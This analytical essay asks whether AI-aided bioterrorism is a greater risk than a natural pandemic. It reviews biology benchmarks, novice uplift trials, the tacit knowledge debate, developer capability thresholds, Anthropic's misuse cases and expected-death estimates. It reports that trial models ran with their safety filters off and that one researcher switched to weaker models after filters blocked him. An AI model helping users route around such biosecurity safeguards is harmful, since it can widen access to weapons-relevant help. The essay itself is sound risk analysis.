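The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows how developers now test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, using two sets of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The newer set, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because someone might use them as weapons. The older one, the Virology Capabilities Test, leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the report, the older test measures relevant knowledge but not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. A text-only model can't take the whole older test, because 172 of its 279 questions require images.

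The Virology Capabilities Test became well known in April 2025. Virologists wrote its questions, which cover practical problems and have answers that are hard to find online. Other virologists, answering questions in their own specialties with internet access, averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, did better than 94% of the experts.

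OpenAI nevertheless judged that o3 was below the threshold for meaningfully helping a novice create a biological threat. Both findings can be true, because a model can outperform a virologist on paper without making an untrained person as capable as one.

Scores have risen so much since then that many tasks no longer help measure what newer models can do. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They used a method from the design of school examinations that estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They also found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risk.

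The qualification "thought to" matters because researchers still know little about how well test scores predict what happens in a laboratory. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) introduced a review of how far these scores are from an estimate of actual risk. In October, he and his colleagues received a grant to study the connection, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

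### Trials with novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that AI made novices much more accurate at solving biology problems on a computer. The study compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, using eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity and allowing up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts with internet access, and the novices with AI outscored the experts on three of them.

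The novices were still wrong most of the time. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts their accuracy at about 17% with AI and 5% without. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best answers out of the AI, even on a computer.

The largest trial in a real laboratory had a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters turned off. The other 76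 had only the internet. Everyone worked without a teacher for up to 39 four-hour sessions, using a harmless virus in tasks that imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Only 4 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 who had the internet alone (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked.

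Too few people succeeded for the trial to rule out a real benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to finish the core sequence, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% succeeded without AI, this means about 9 people in 100 would succeed with it, and probably no more than 16, compared with 7 without it.

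Hong and colleagues added the pooled analysis after they had seen how few people succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, both analyses make it hard to believe that mid-2025 models turned ordinary students into competent virologists. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory also found no significant difference, but it shows little because it had only ten participants, all employees who had never done laboratory work.

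### Why a high test score need not mean uplift

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why AI helped much less in the laboratory than its test scores implied. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

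Mistakes also matter more in a long project than on a test. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a person gets each one right 80% of the time and cannot retry. The chance of finishing is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% per step, it is about 35%. Someone can therefore score well on questions about single steps and still usually fail to finish the project, but a moderate improvement at every step could triple the success rate. These figures only illustrate the pattern, because real projects allow second attempts, as the trial did.

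A later analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, somewhat changed the interpretation of the trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reported it in November in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. The researchers read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one task that began with a planning decision participants could make entirely on a computer.

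The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had made this decision correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the hands-on work was most of the difficulty. According to the notebooks, however, only 29 began their last attempt with a workable plan. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore about 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

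Sixty people in the AI group asked for materials. If all of them had started with a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the trial's main result describes models that are now more than a year old, and its known errors suggest that uplift is greater today. Nobody has published a repeat of the trial with the latest models.

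The people most likely to attempt an attack may not be novices. A group could recruit someone with a biology degree, who would ask better questions and notice more of the errors. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates draw up plans for a catastrophic scenario, on paper only. Those with AI scored 64% on average and those with only the internet scored 37%, but the assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. There is no laboratory evidence on trained people. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* urges researchers to begin piloting laboratory trials with them now, and says nobody yet knows whether trials like Active Site's overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

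The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### The argument over tacit knowledge

Sceptics think these researchers are looking for the danger in the wrong place. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, points out that since the 1980s people have claimed that one new biological technology after another would put weapons within reach of amateurs. She argues that weapons programmes struggled with tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey, and that lack of access to technology seldom held them back.

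Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at an institute in Russia designed it and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not make it until some of the designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the site took another three years of experiments, and the whole effort took five. These professionals had the resources of a superpower and the complete recipe, which is more than any chat model would give a terrorist.

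She adds that some of this knowledge is held collectively by teams, so no single person could pass it on, and it disappears when the team breaks up. A secret group usually starts with little expertise, and the precautions it takes to avoid detection make it harder for members to learn from one another.

Her second argument is that designing an agent does not give a group a weapon. The group would still have to produce the agent, keep it stable, test it and find a way to deliver it. Each stage requires different skills, and a failure at one can ruin the work done at the others. The American and Soviet programmes both lost agents to contamination at times. Most studies of AI examine only the design stage, so they make building a weapon look easier than it is. The same criticism applies to Gates's January sentence, which goes no further than "design".

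Other sceptics argue that AI adds little because the information is already public. The best evidence for this is a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams planned a biological attack on paper. Teams with a chat model did not produce significantly more workable plans, in the statistical sense, than teams with only the internet. But the models of that time were much weaker, and they sometimes refused to answer because of their safeguards. The more recent trials also gave the comparison group the internet, and the people with AI did far better on computer tasks. Public information is evidently more useful when AI can find it, explain it and apply it to a particular problem.

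In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio respond to the argument from tacit knowledge by saying that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students, including high-school pupils, enter a competition to engineer living systems each year. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but believe that the simplest routes to harm don't require it.

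The Active Site trial gives them some support. Its designers expected novices to struggle with growing cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, but more than half of those with only the internet succeeded. This also helps the sceptics. If people can learn such skills from videos, the barrier is lower than many supposed, but AI is less to blame.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical skills alone, but it is a single success, in chemistry rather than biology, and it leaves out the many people who tried something similar and gave up.

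These replies are much stronger on laboratory skill than on production and delivery. The usual answer on production and delivery is that the Soviet examples are a poor guide to contagious diseases, because only a weapon that does not spread has to be made in bulk. That is a fair point about scale, and contagious diseases are the relevant case for a comparison with pandemics. But an attacker would still have to make the agent correctly and know that they had done so.

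Automation might eventually make the argument less important, because users of an automated laboratory need less practical skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. But people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed, and the demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with the laboratory.

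### Developers' safeguards and the "bio threshold"

AI companies have had to act before researchers could settle any of this. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution, because the model's test results had improved to the point where the company could no longer rule out the danger. OpenAI took a similar step that July. It began treating its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

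The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, was led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written with help from more than 100 experts. It said that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also said that it was difficult to tell how much practical obstacles still limited people's ability to do so.

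Later models have made the companies more worried. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. The company judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for new ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

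In August Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that it offers to the public, could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. It said the model could give malicious users abilities they could not find anywhere else. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability to make biological weapons.

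These assessments can be used to test Gates's September claim that AI had crossed "the bio threshold" early in 2026. There are several thresholds, which differ in who sets them and what they require, though Gates spoke as though there were one.

| Threshold | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significant help for people with a basic technical background | Treated as reached, as a precaution, since May 2025 |
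| OpenAI, "High" | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Treated as reached, as a precaution, since July 2025 |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Help that could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers | Judged not crossed in June 2026, with less confidence than before |
| Gates | Small groups able to design new pathogens | Crossed early in 2026, he said |

Gates's description is closest to Anthropic's threshold for new weapons. Osmonbekov reported that Gates told Klein AI could help make a pathogen "worse than smallpox". Three months earlier, Anthropic, which had tested Mythos 5 and knew more about it than Gates did, had concluded that the model did not cross that threshold. The thresholds for known weapons don't fit Gates's date well, because both companies had begun in mid-2025 to act as if their models had reached them.

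Gates went even further when he said that AI's ability to help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions of people "exists today". None of the assessments or trials above establishes that. They measure knowledge, planning and parts of laboratory work, but the death toll would also depend on everything that happens after those stages.

The evidence supports a weaker version of his claim, that something changed between 2025 and 2026. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its 2025 models had clearly been unable to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, and that it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models. Gates treated this loss of certainty as a finding that current models can give such help. He may turn out to be right, but he offered no evidence beyond what Anthropic already had. Outside reviewers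 of a later Mythos model urged the company to develop new tests for this capability threshold with independent groups.

The use of a single threshold may also be ending. According to *Section 2*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

In the same interview, Gates said that AI had also crossed a threshold for cyberattacks, and developers give that claim more support. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026), published that month, that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

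According to Constantin, Gates complained that Anthropic had made the filters on Mythos and Fable too strict, so that people asking about cancer were passed down to weaker models. The same knowledge can be used for medicine and weapons, and a filter often can't distinguish the two purposes from the question alone.

### The five cases that Anthropic reported

The September report is the evidence Gates cited to Congress in December. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its products for biological weapons. Three of the five cases concerned research on viruses and two concerned toxins. Anthropic linked at least four of the cases to state-backed research or state institutions in countries where it does not offer its services. It withheld the names of the countries, institutions and biological agents.

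Claude's help varied a good deal. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because filters blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic judged that this help was mostly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The filters hardly interfered with the two toxin projects, because Anthropic had built the filters to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were specialists working on new compounds, largely for medical purposes. None of the cases involved the Fable or Mythos models.

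Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who saw the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. But Anthropic described the users as working scientists, did not assert that they intended harm, and said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat that Claude was making worse.

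The more cautious reading fits the published facts better, although Anthropic may know more than it has disclosed. All five projects could have had legitimate purposes. They were suspicious because of the combination of the subject, the institution and the efforts to hide who was asking. Anthropic points out that even the people doing such work may not know its purpose, as in the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive.

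The cases are weak evidence for Gates's January warning. They show that trained scientists, some with state support, find AI models useful for research that could also help develop weapons, but a terrorist group would not have those scientists' laboratories or colleagues.

The absence of terrorists from the report is not very reassuring. Anthropic presented a selection of notable cases and did not claim the list was complete. When it examined 30 days of activity more systematically, it looked at hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search could not have found a small private group. A group that had downloaded an open-weight model would also leave no trace in any company's records, so a report like this one is least able to detect the kind of misuse Gates described in January.

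### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are now some months behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about three months, on an index that combines many tests of general ability. The gap in biology could be larger or smaller. Companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so the full gap is larger than the gap between released models.

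In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how much the model might help a malicious user cause biological harm. The company trained a copy further to make it as capable as possible in biology. Even this version did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" level of biological capability, and it was at most slightly better at biology than open-weight models that people could already download.

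That result is now well out of date. The closed models that first led developers to tighten their safeguards came out between May and July 2025. Even if open-weight models were a full year behind, they would have reached roughly the same level by mid-2026. Participants in the Active Site trial used models of that generation without safety filters, so the trial is a reasonable guide to how much open-weight models can help a novice. It found a modest benefit at most.

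The models that worry Anthropic more came out in the spring and summer of 2026. If open-weight models lag six months behind, one as capable as Mythos 5 would appear around the end of 2026. If they lag a year behind, it would appear in June 2027. So Gates's warning about open tools is more convincing as a forecast for the next year or so than as a description of early 2026.

Academic groups develop many biological design tools and publish them for anyone to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing tools, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A separate survey of 375 tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Using these tools well still requires training in biology, and a group without it would need help from a chat model or a person.

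## Whether AI-aided bioterrorism is a greater risk than a natural pandemic

Gates ranked AI-aided bioterrorism above a natural pandemic without saying whether "greater" meant more probable, deadlier or worse on both counts together. Risk analysts usually combine the two:

expected deaths per year = yearly probability × average deaths if it happens

A 10% annual chance of 1 million deaths and a 1% annual chance of 10 million both come to 100,000 expected deaths a year, though they differ in likelihood and death toll. The letter's ranking of AI-aided bioterrorism above a natural pandemic could therefore be right on one of these three measures and wrong on another.

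### Past attacks by non-state groups

In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a commune in Oregon, contaminated food in ten restaurants with salmonella. They hoped to win a county election by making other voters too ill to turn out. The bacteria made 751 people ill and killed nobody.

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a far larger scale. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but caused no known deaths. Its anthrax was a vaccine strain that could not cause serious disease. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction (Righetti, 2025). Aum's deadliest attack used a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which it released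 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing thirteen people.

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, a single government specialist carried out the deadliest of these biological attacks, while a rich cult with its own laboratories killed nobody with biological weapons.

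None of the attacks started an epidemic, mainly because anthrax and botulism do not spread from person to person and salmonella seldom does. Aum reportedly sent members to Zaire in 1992 to look for Ebola, but there is no sign they found any. Most terrorists have had little reason to want a contagious weapon. They usually seek attention or political concessions, and an epidemic would kill their own supporters too. Righetti notes that Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax.

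The absence of a terrorist epidemic is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of one had been 2% a year, the world would still have had a 43% chance of getting from 1984 to 2026 without one (0.98⁴²). At 0.3% a year, it would have had an 88% chance. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one. The scarcity of near misses is stronger evidence. A University of Maryland database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and no terrorist is known to have come close to releasing a disease that could spread around the world.

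### Earlier forecasts of an attack

In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar published a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. The chlorine bombs that insurgents set off in Iraq in 2007 may count as such an attack, but no biological attack of any size took place.

In December 2008, a commission created by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent made a more famous forecast. It said that unless governments acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. The US intelligence chief endorsed the forecast within a month.

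The WMD Commission gave four reasons, which it repeated in its 2010 report card, *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism*. Terrorists were trying to get such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, al-Qaeda had the organisation to use them, and technology was making them easier to obtain. The last reason is close to Gates's argument, but it concerns biotechnology instead of AI.

The forecast was vague about what would count as an attack. Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, complained that the government estimate behind it covered anything from a nuclear explosion to a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people", according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. By that standard, the forecast arguably came true in April 2013, when a Mississippi man mailed letters containing the toxin ricin to President Obama and a senator, though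 the letters hurt nobody. But the 2010 report card said the likely attack would "fundamentally change the character of life" in democracies, and nothing like that happened.

The forecast failed on the stricter reading. If "more likely than not" meant 60%, its Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have earned. The commission can't easily claim that its warning prevented the attack, because in 2010 it gave the government an F for the ability to respond quickly to a biological attack.

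The commission's failed forecast shows that easier access to technology, even combined with terrorists who want a weapon, doesn't necessarily lead to an attack as soon as well-informed people expect. It doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, since the pandemic warnings of 2005 also looked wrong for more than a decade.

### The bet between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, made a more precise forecast on the website Long Bets. He predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one event, within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. In a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), they said that Rees had hoped to lose.

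Pinker argued that a specific kind of extreme event that has never happened is unlikely to happen soon. Few people want senseless destruction, he said, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a disease. Complicated plots also tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence or betrayal. Rees replied that a low success rate is not very reassuring when one successful attack could spread disease around the world. He worried most about a loner with biological training who did not care who died, since governments and terrorist groups with definite aims have reason to avoid a weapon they cannot control.

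COVID-19 caused more than a million casualties well before the deadline, but Rees had excluded natural pandemics from the bet, so the winner depends on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts believed that it had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men agreed to wait before naming a winner because they could not dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

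The origin of COVID-19 was still in dispute in 2026. WHO (2025) published the findings of a panel of 27 experts, who said they had not received much of the information they needed. Health Policy Watch reported that an animal source had the most support, though the findings were inconclusive, and that the idea that the virus had been deliberately manipulated was "largely unsupported". The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) argues for a laboratory origin. Carlson (2026) reports in *Animal spillover?* that the release of former government scientist Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the argument in July 2026.

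Even if Rees eventually wins, that would do little to support Gates, because the bet covered error as well as terror, and a laboratory leak would be an error. A confirmed leak would show that human activity can start a pandemic, which matters for laboratory safety, but it would not be evidence of what terrorists can do.

### What AI might change

This history may be a poor guide because some past attackers lacked skills that AI could now supply. Aum, the best example, had money, laboratories, several years and a willingness to kill indiscriminately, but its biologists made basic mistakes. A tool that could find and explain those mistakes might have helped Aum a great deal, but it would have helped a specialist like Ivins much less.

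Righetti tried to quantify this reply for attackers working alone or in groups of up to five. He estimated how many people could make a known virus and avoid being stopped, how many of them would try in a given year, and how often a released virus would start an epidemic, which he defined as more than 10,000 deaths. He drew on past cases, comparisons with other kinds of violence, interviews and a survey of forecasters.

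He estimates that about 89,000 people have the ability today, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000. Hardly any of them would want to use it, so he put the chance of an attack at about 1% a year. Roughly one attack in five would start an epidemic. Combining the ranges in a simulation gave a median chance of 0.15% a year for an attack that starts an epidemic.

He then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make an influenza virus, and also helped attackers plan. The number of capable people rose elevenfold, to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rose only sevenfold, to 1.05% a year. He expected the newcomers to be much less likely to attempt an attack than people with doctorates in laboratory biology, partly because specialists are more aware of the possibility and more confident of success.

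Past attacks stayed small because attackers lacked skill and few people wanted to start an epidemic. AI thus weakens the first constraint much more than the second. Righetti allowed for some effect on motive by doubling the rate at which science graduates would try, because an easier task attracts more people. His scenario is still hypothetical. In the Active Site trial, AI did not measurably increase the share of novices who completed the core tasks, and an increase of ten percentage points on a harder task would be large.

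His estimate leaves out organisations the size of Aum, which fit Gates's phrase "a non-government group" at least as well as a lone attacker does. Partly for this reason, he considered his figures a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

### What experts estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, describes the largest survey of expert opinion on the subject. The institute asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology, and 22 people with excellent forecasting records, to estimate the chance that human action would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

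Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. By the experts' reasoning, the risk should already have been 1.5%.

Later forecasts did not rise. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 skilled forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a similar question in connection with the Active Site trial. Their median was again 0.3%, although this time an epidemic that caused $1 trillion of damage also counted. When 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted those results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

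The two panels differed, so comparing them can't establish whether people changed their minds. But the comparison suggests that the 1.5% figure should be given less weight than the 0.2–0.3%. People may overestimate in advance how much a piece of news would change their views, and by the time of the second survey it was clearer that a high test score did not mean success in a laboratory.

Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, but they overestimated how much it would help people in practice. The median forecast was that 27% of the trial's AI group would finish the core tasks, and 5% did. Virologists made the worst predictions, with a median of 40%. Respondents also disagreed about the danger. In the first round of the second survey, a quarter of them put the risk at or below 0.005%, and a quarter put it at or above 1%, which is 200 times as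 high.

"Human-caused" includes laboratory accidents and, in principle, attacks by governments. Gates described a much narrower event, a deliberate attack by a non-government group using open AI tools. Because the broader category includes such attacks, the experts' estimates, if correct, are upper limits on the probability of what he described.

### The two risks at matching death tolls

A fair comparison uses the same death toll for both risks. Gates's January 2025 estimate for natural pandemics, reported in Fortune (2025), cannot be used this way because he did not say how many deaths would make an outbreak count. The estimate still helps to interpret the letter. If "greater" meant more probable, he would have to believe that the chance of AI-aided bioterrorism was above his estimate for natural pandemics of 2.6–4.0% a year, which is roughly ten times the median expert's estimate for all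 human-caused epidemics.

In the past hundred years, at least five new diseases or strains have each killed more than 100,000 people: the flus of 1957, 1968 and 2009, HIV and COVID-19. That is a natural rate of roughly 5% a year. Published estimates of the chance of a natural epidemic that kills 10 million people are around 2–4% a year. Nobody has surveyed experts on human-caused epidemics of that size, but every epidemic that kills 10 million people also kills 100,000. So if the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people is 0.3%, the chance of one that kills 10 million cannot be higher.

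The best evidence on the largest disasters is a forecasting tournament held in 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converted its results into yearly chances of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity, now about 80 million people. The specialists expected the yearly chance of such a pandemic from a genetically engineered pathogen to nearly double after 2030, rising by 0.17 percentage points from an implied level of about 0.2%. They expected the chance from a natural pathogen to rise by 50%, or 0.07 points, from about 0.14%. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the median forecasts for human extinction by 2100 from the specialists and from the tournament's skilled generalist forecasters.

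| Size of disaster | Natural | Human-caused or engineered | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 deaths | About 5% a year | 0.2–0.3% a year | Natural, by 17 to 25 times |
| The same, if AI matches top virologists | About 5% a year | 1.5% a year | Natural, by about 3 times |
| Over 10 million deaths | 2–4% a year | At most 0.3% a year | Natural, by at least 7 times |
| Over 1% of humanity, specialists | About 0.14% a year | About 0.2% a year | Engineered, slightly |
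| Extinction by 2100, generalists | 0.0018% | 0.01% | Engineered, by about 6 times |
| Extinction by 2100, specialists | 0.01% | 1% | Engineered, by 100 times |

A natural pandemic is much more likely than AI-aided bioterrorism to kill 10 million people, the threshold Gates used in 2015, but at some higher death toll bioterrorism becomes the more likely cause. A reader who worries mainly about the end of civilisation can therefore agree with Gates that bioterrorism is the greater risk.

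The last three rows are much weaker evidence than the first three. The tournament included very few specialists in biological risk, and many of them were already worried about human extinction. Their answers are also hard to reconcile with the later surveys. If the yearly chance is 0.2% for engineered pandemics that kill 80 million people and 0.2–0.3% for all human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000, then nearly every epidemic in the second group would have to be several times deadlier than COVID-19. The tournament's specialists also expected fewer biological attacks with at least 100,000 deaths than the generalists did, yet gave higher odds of a catastrophe.

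*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, does not separate biological risks from other AI risks. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. For much smaller disasters, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, respondents most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower.

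### How deadly an attack would have to be

An unlikely attack could still cause more expected deaths than natural pandemics if it were deadly enough. The five natural epidemics since 1926 have killed about 70 million people, nearly all through HIV and COVID-19. That is about 700,000 deaths a year, or 14 million per epidemic. The simulations by Madhav and colleagues give a similar result. In them, the annual chance of at least 10 million deaths is 4.2% and the chance of at least 35 million is 2%, which implies at least 920,000 expected deaths a year (2.2% × 10 million + 2% × 35 million).

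For attacks to match 700,000 expected deaths a year, the average toll must be 700,000 divided by the yearly probability:

| Yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic | Where the figure comes from | Average deaths needed | Compared with the natural average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Median after the trial | 350 million | 25 times |
| 0.3% | Median in the 2025 study | 233 million | 17 times |
| 0.7% | Median if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift | 100 million | 7 times |
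| 1.5% | Median in 2025 if AI matched top virologists | 47 million | 3 times |

These figures credit every human-caused epidemic to terrorists. If half of them were accidents, the deaths needed would double.

Gates said in September that AI could help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions of people. A toll that large would make his January ranking true even at an annual probability of 0.3%. But he was describing what an attack might do, and the calculation should use the average death toll of all attacks that start an epidemic, including those that governments contain early.

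Righetti assumed a much lower average of 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million, based on the severity of natural epidemics. In a scenario where AI or other tools also helped attackers find a new virus, he raised the average to 10 million, with a range up to 100 million. To match the expected annual deaths from natural pandemics, a terrorist epidemic would need a 28% chance of occurring each year if it killed 2.5 million people, or 7% if it killed 10 million.

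His estimates of expected deaths are correspondingly low: 2,000 a year today, 14,000 with AI help in the laboratory and in planning, and 52,000 if attackers also had a new virus. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed his work, and their median estimates were 2,000 for today and 8,000 with AI help.

However, his figures are medians from many simulations, while expected deaths are an average, which a few enormous disasters can pull far above the median. If his results follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude, the averages are about four times as high. The most dangerous scenario would then cause about 210,000 deaths a year, still less than a third of the natural figure. The top of his range for that scenario, 985,000, is above the natural figure, so even on his assumptions there is a roughly one in twenty chance that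 the ranking is right.

### Which inputs matter most

AI companies most often test how much their models help people in a laboratory, but that help alone does not determine whether AI-aided bioterrorism is a greater risk than a natural pandemic. When Righetti raised the share of science graduates who could make a virus from 1% to 10% and changed nothing else, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. An attacker would still have to want an epidemic, avoid the police and release something that spreads.

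The number of people who would try is more uncertain. Righetti's range for biologists with doctorates runs from 0.03 to 3 per million each year, and public records may miss most attempts. Those records show about one ricin case every three years in the United States, while some specialists told him the true number was above ten a year. If public records missed attempts to cause an epidemic at the same rate, the true number would be about thirty times higher, and his baseline risk of 0.15% a year would become 4.5%, as high as the natural risk. But the hidden attempts would also have failed to start an epidemic, which implies a lower success rate, so they would raise the overall risk much less than this multiplication suggests.

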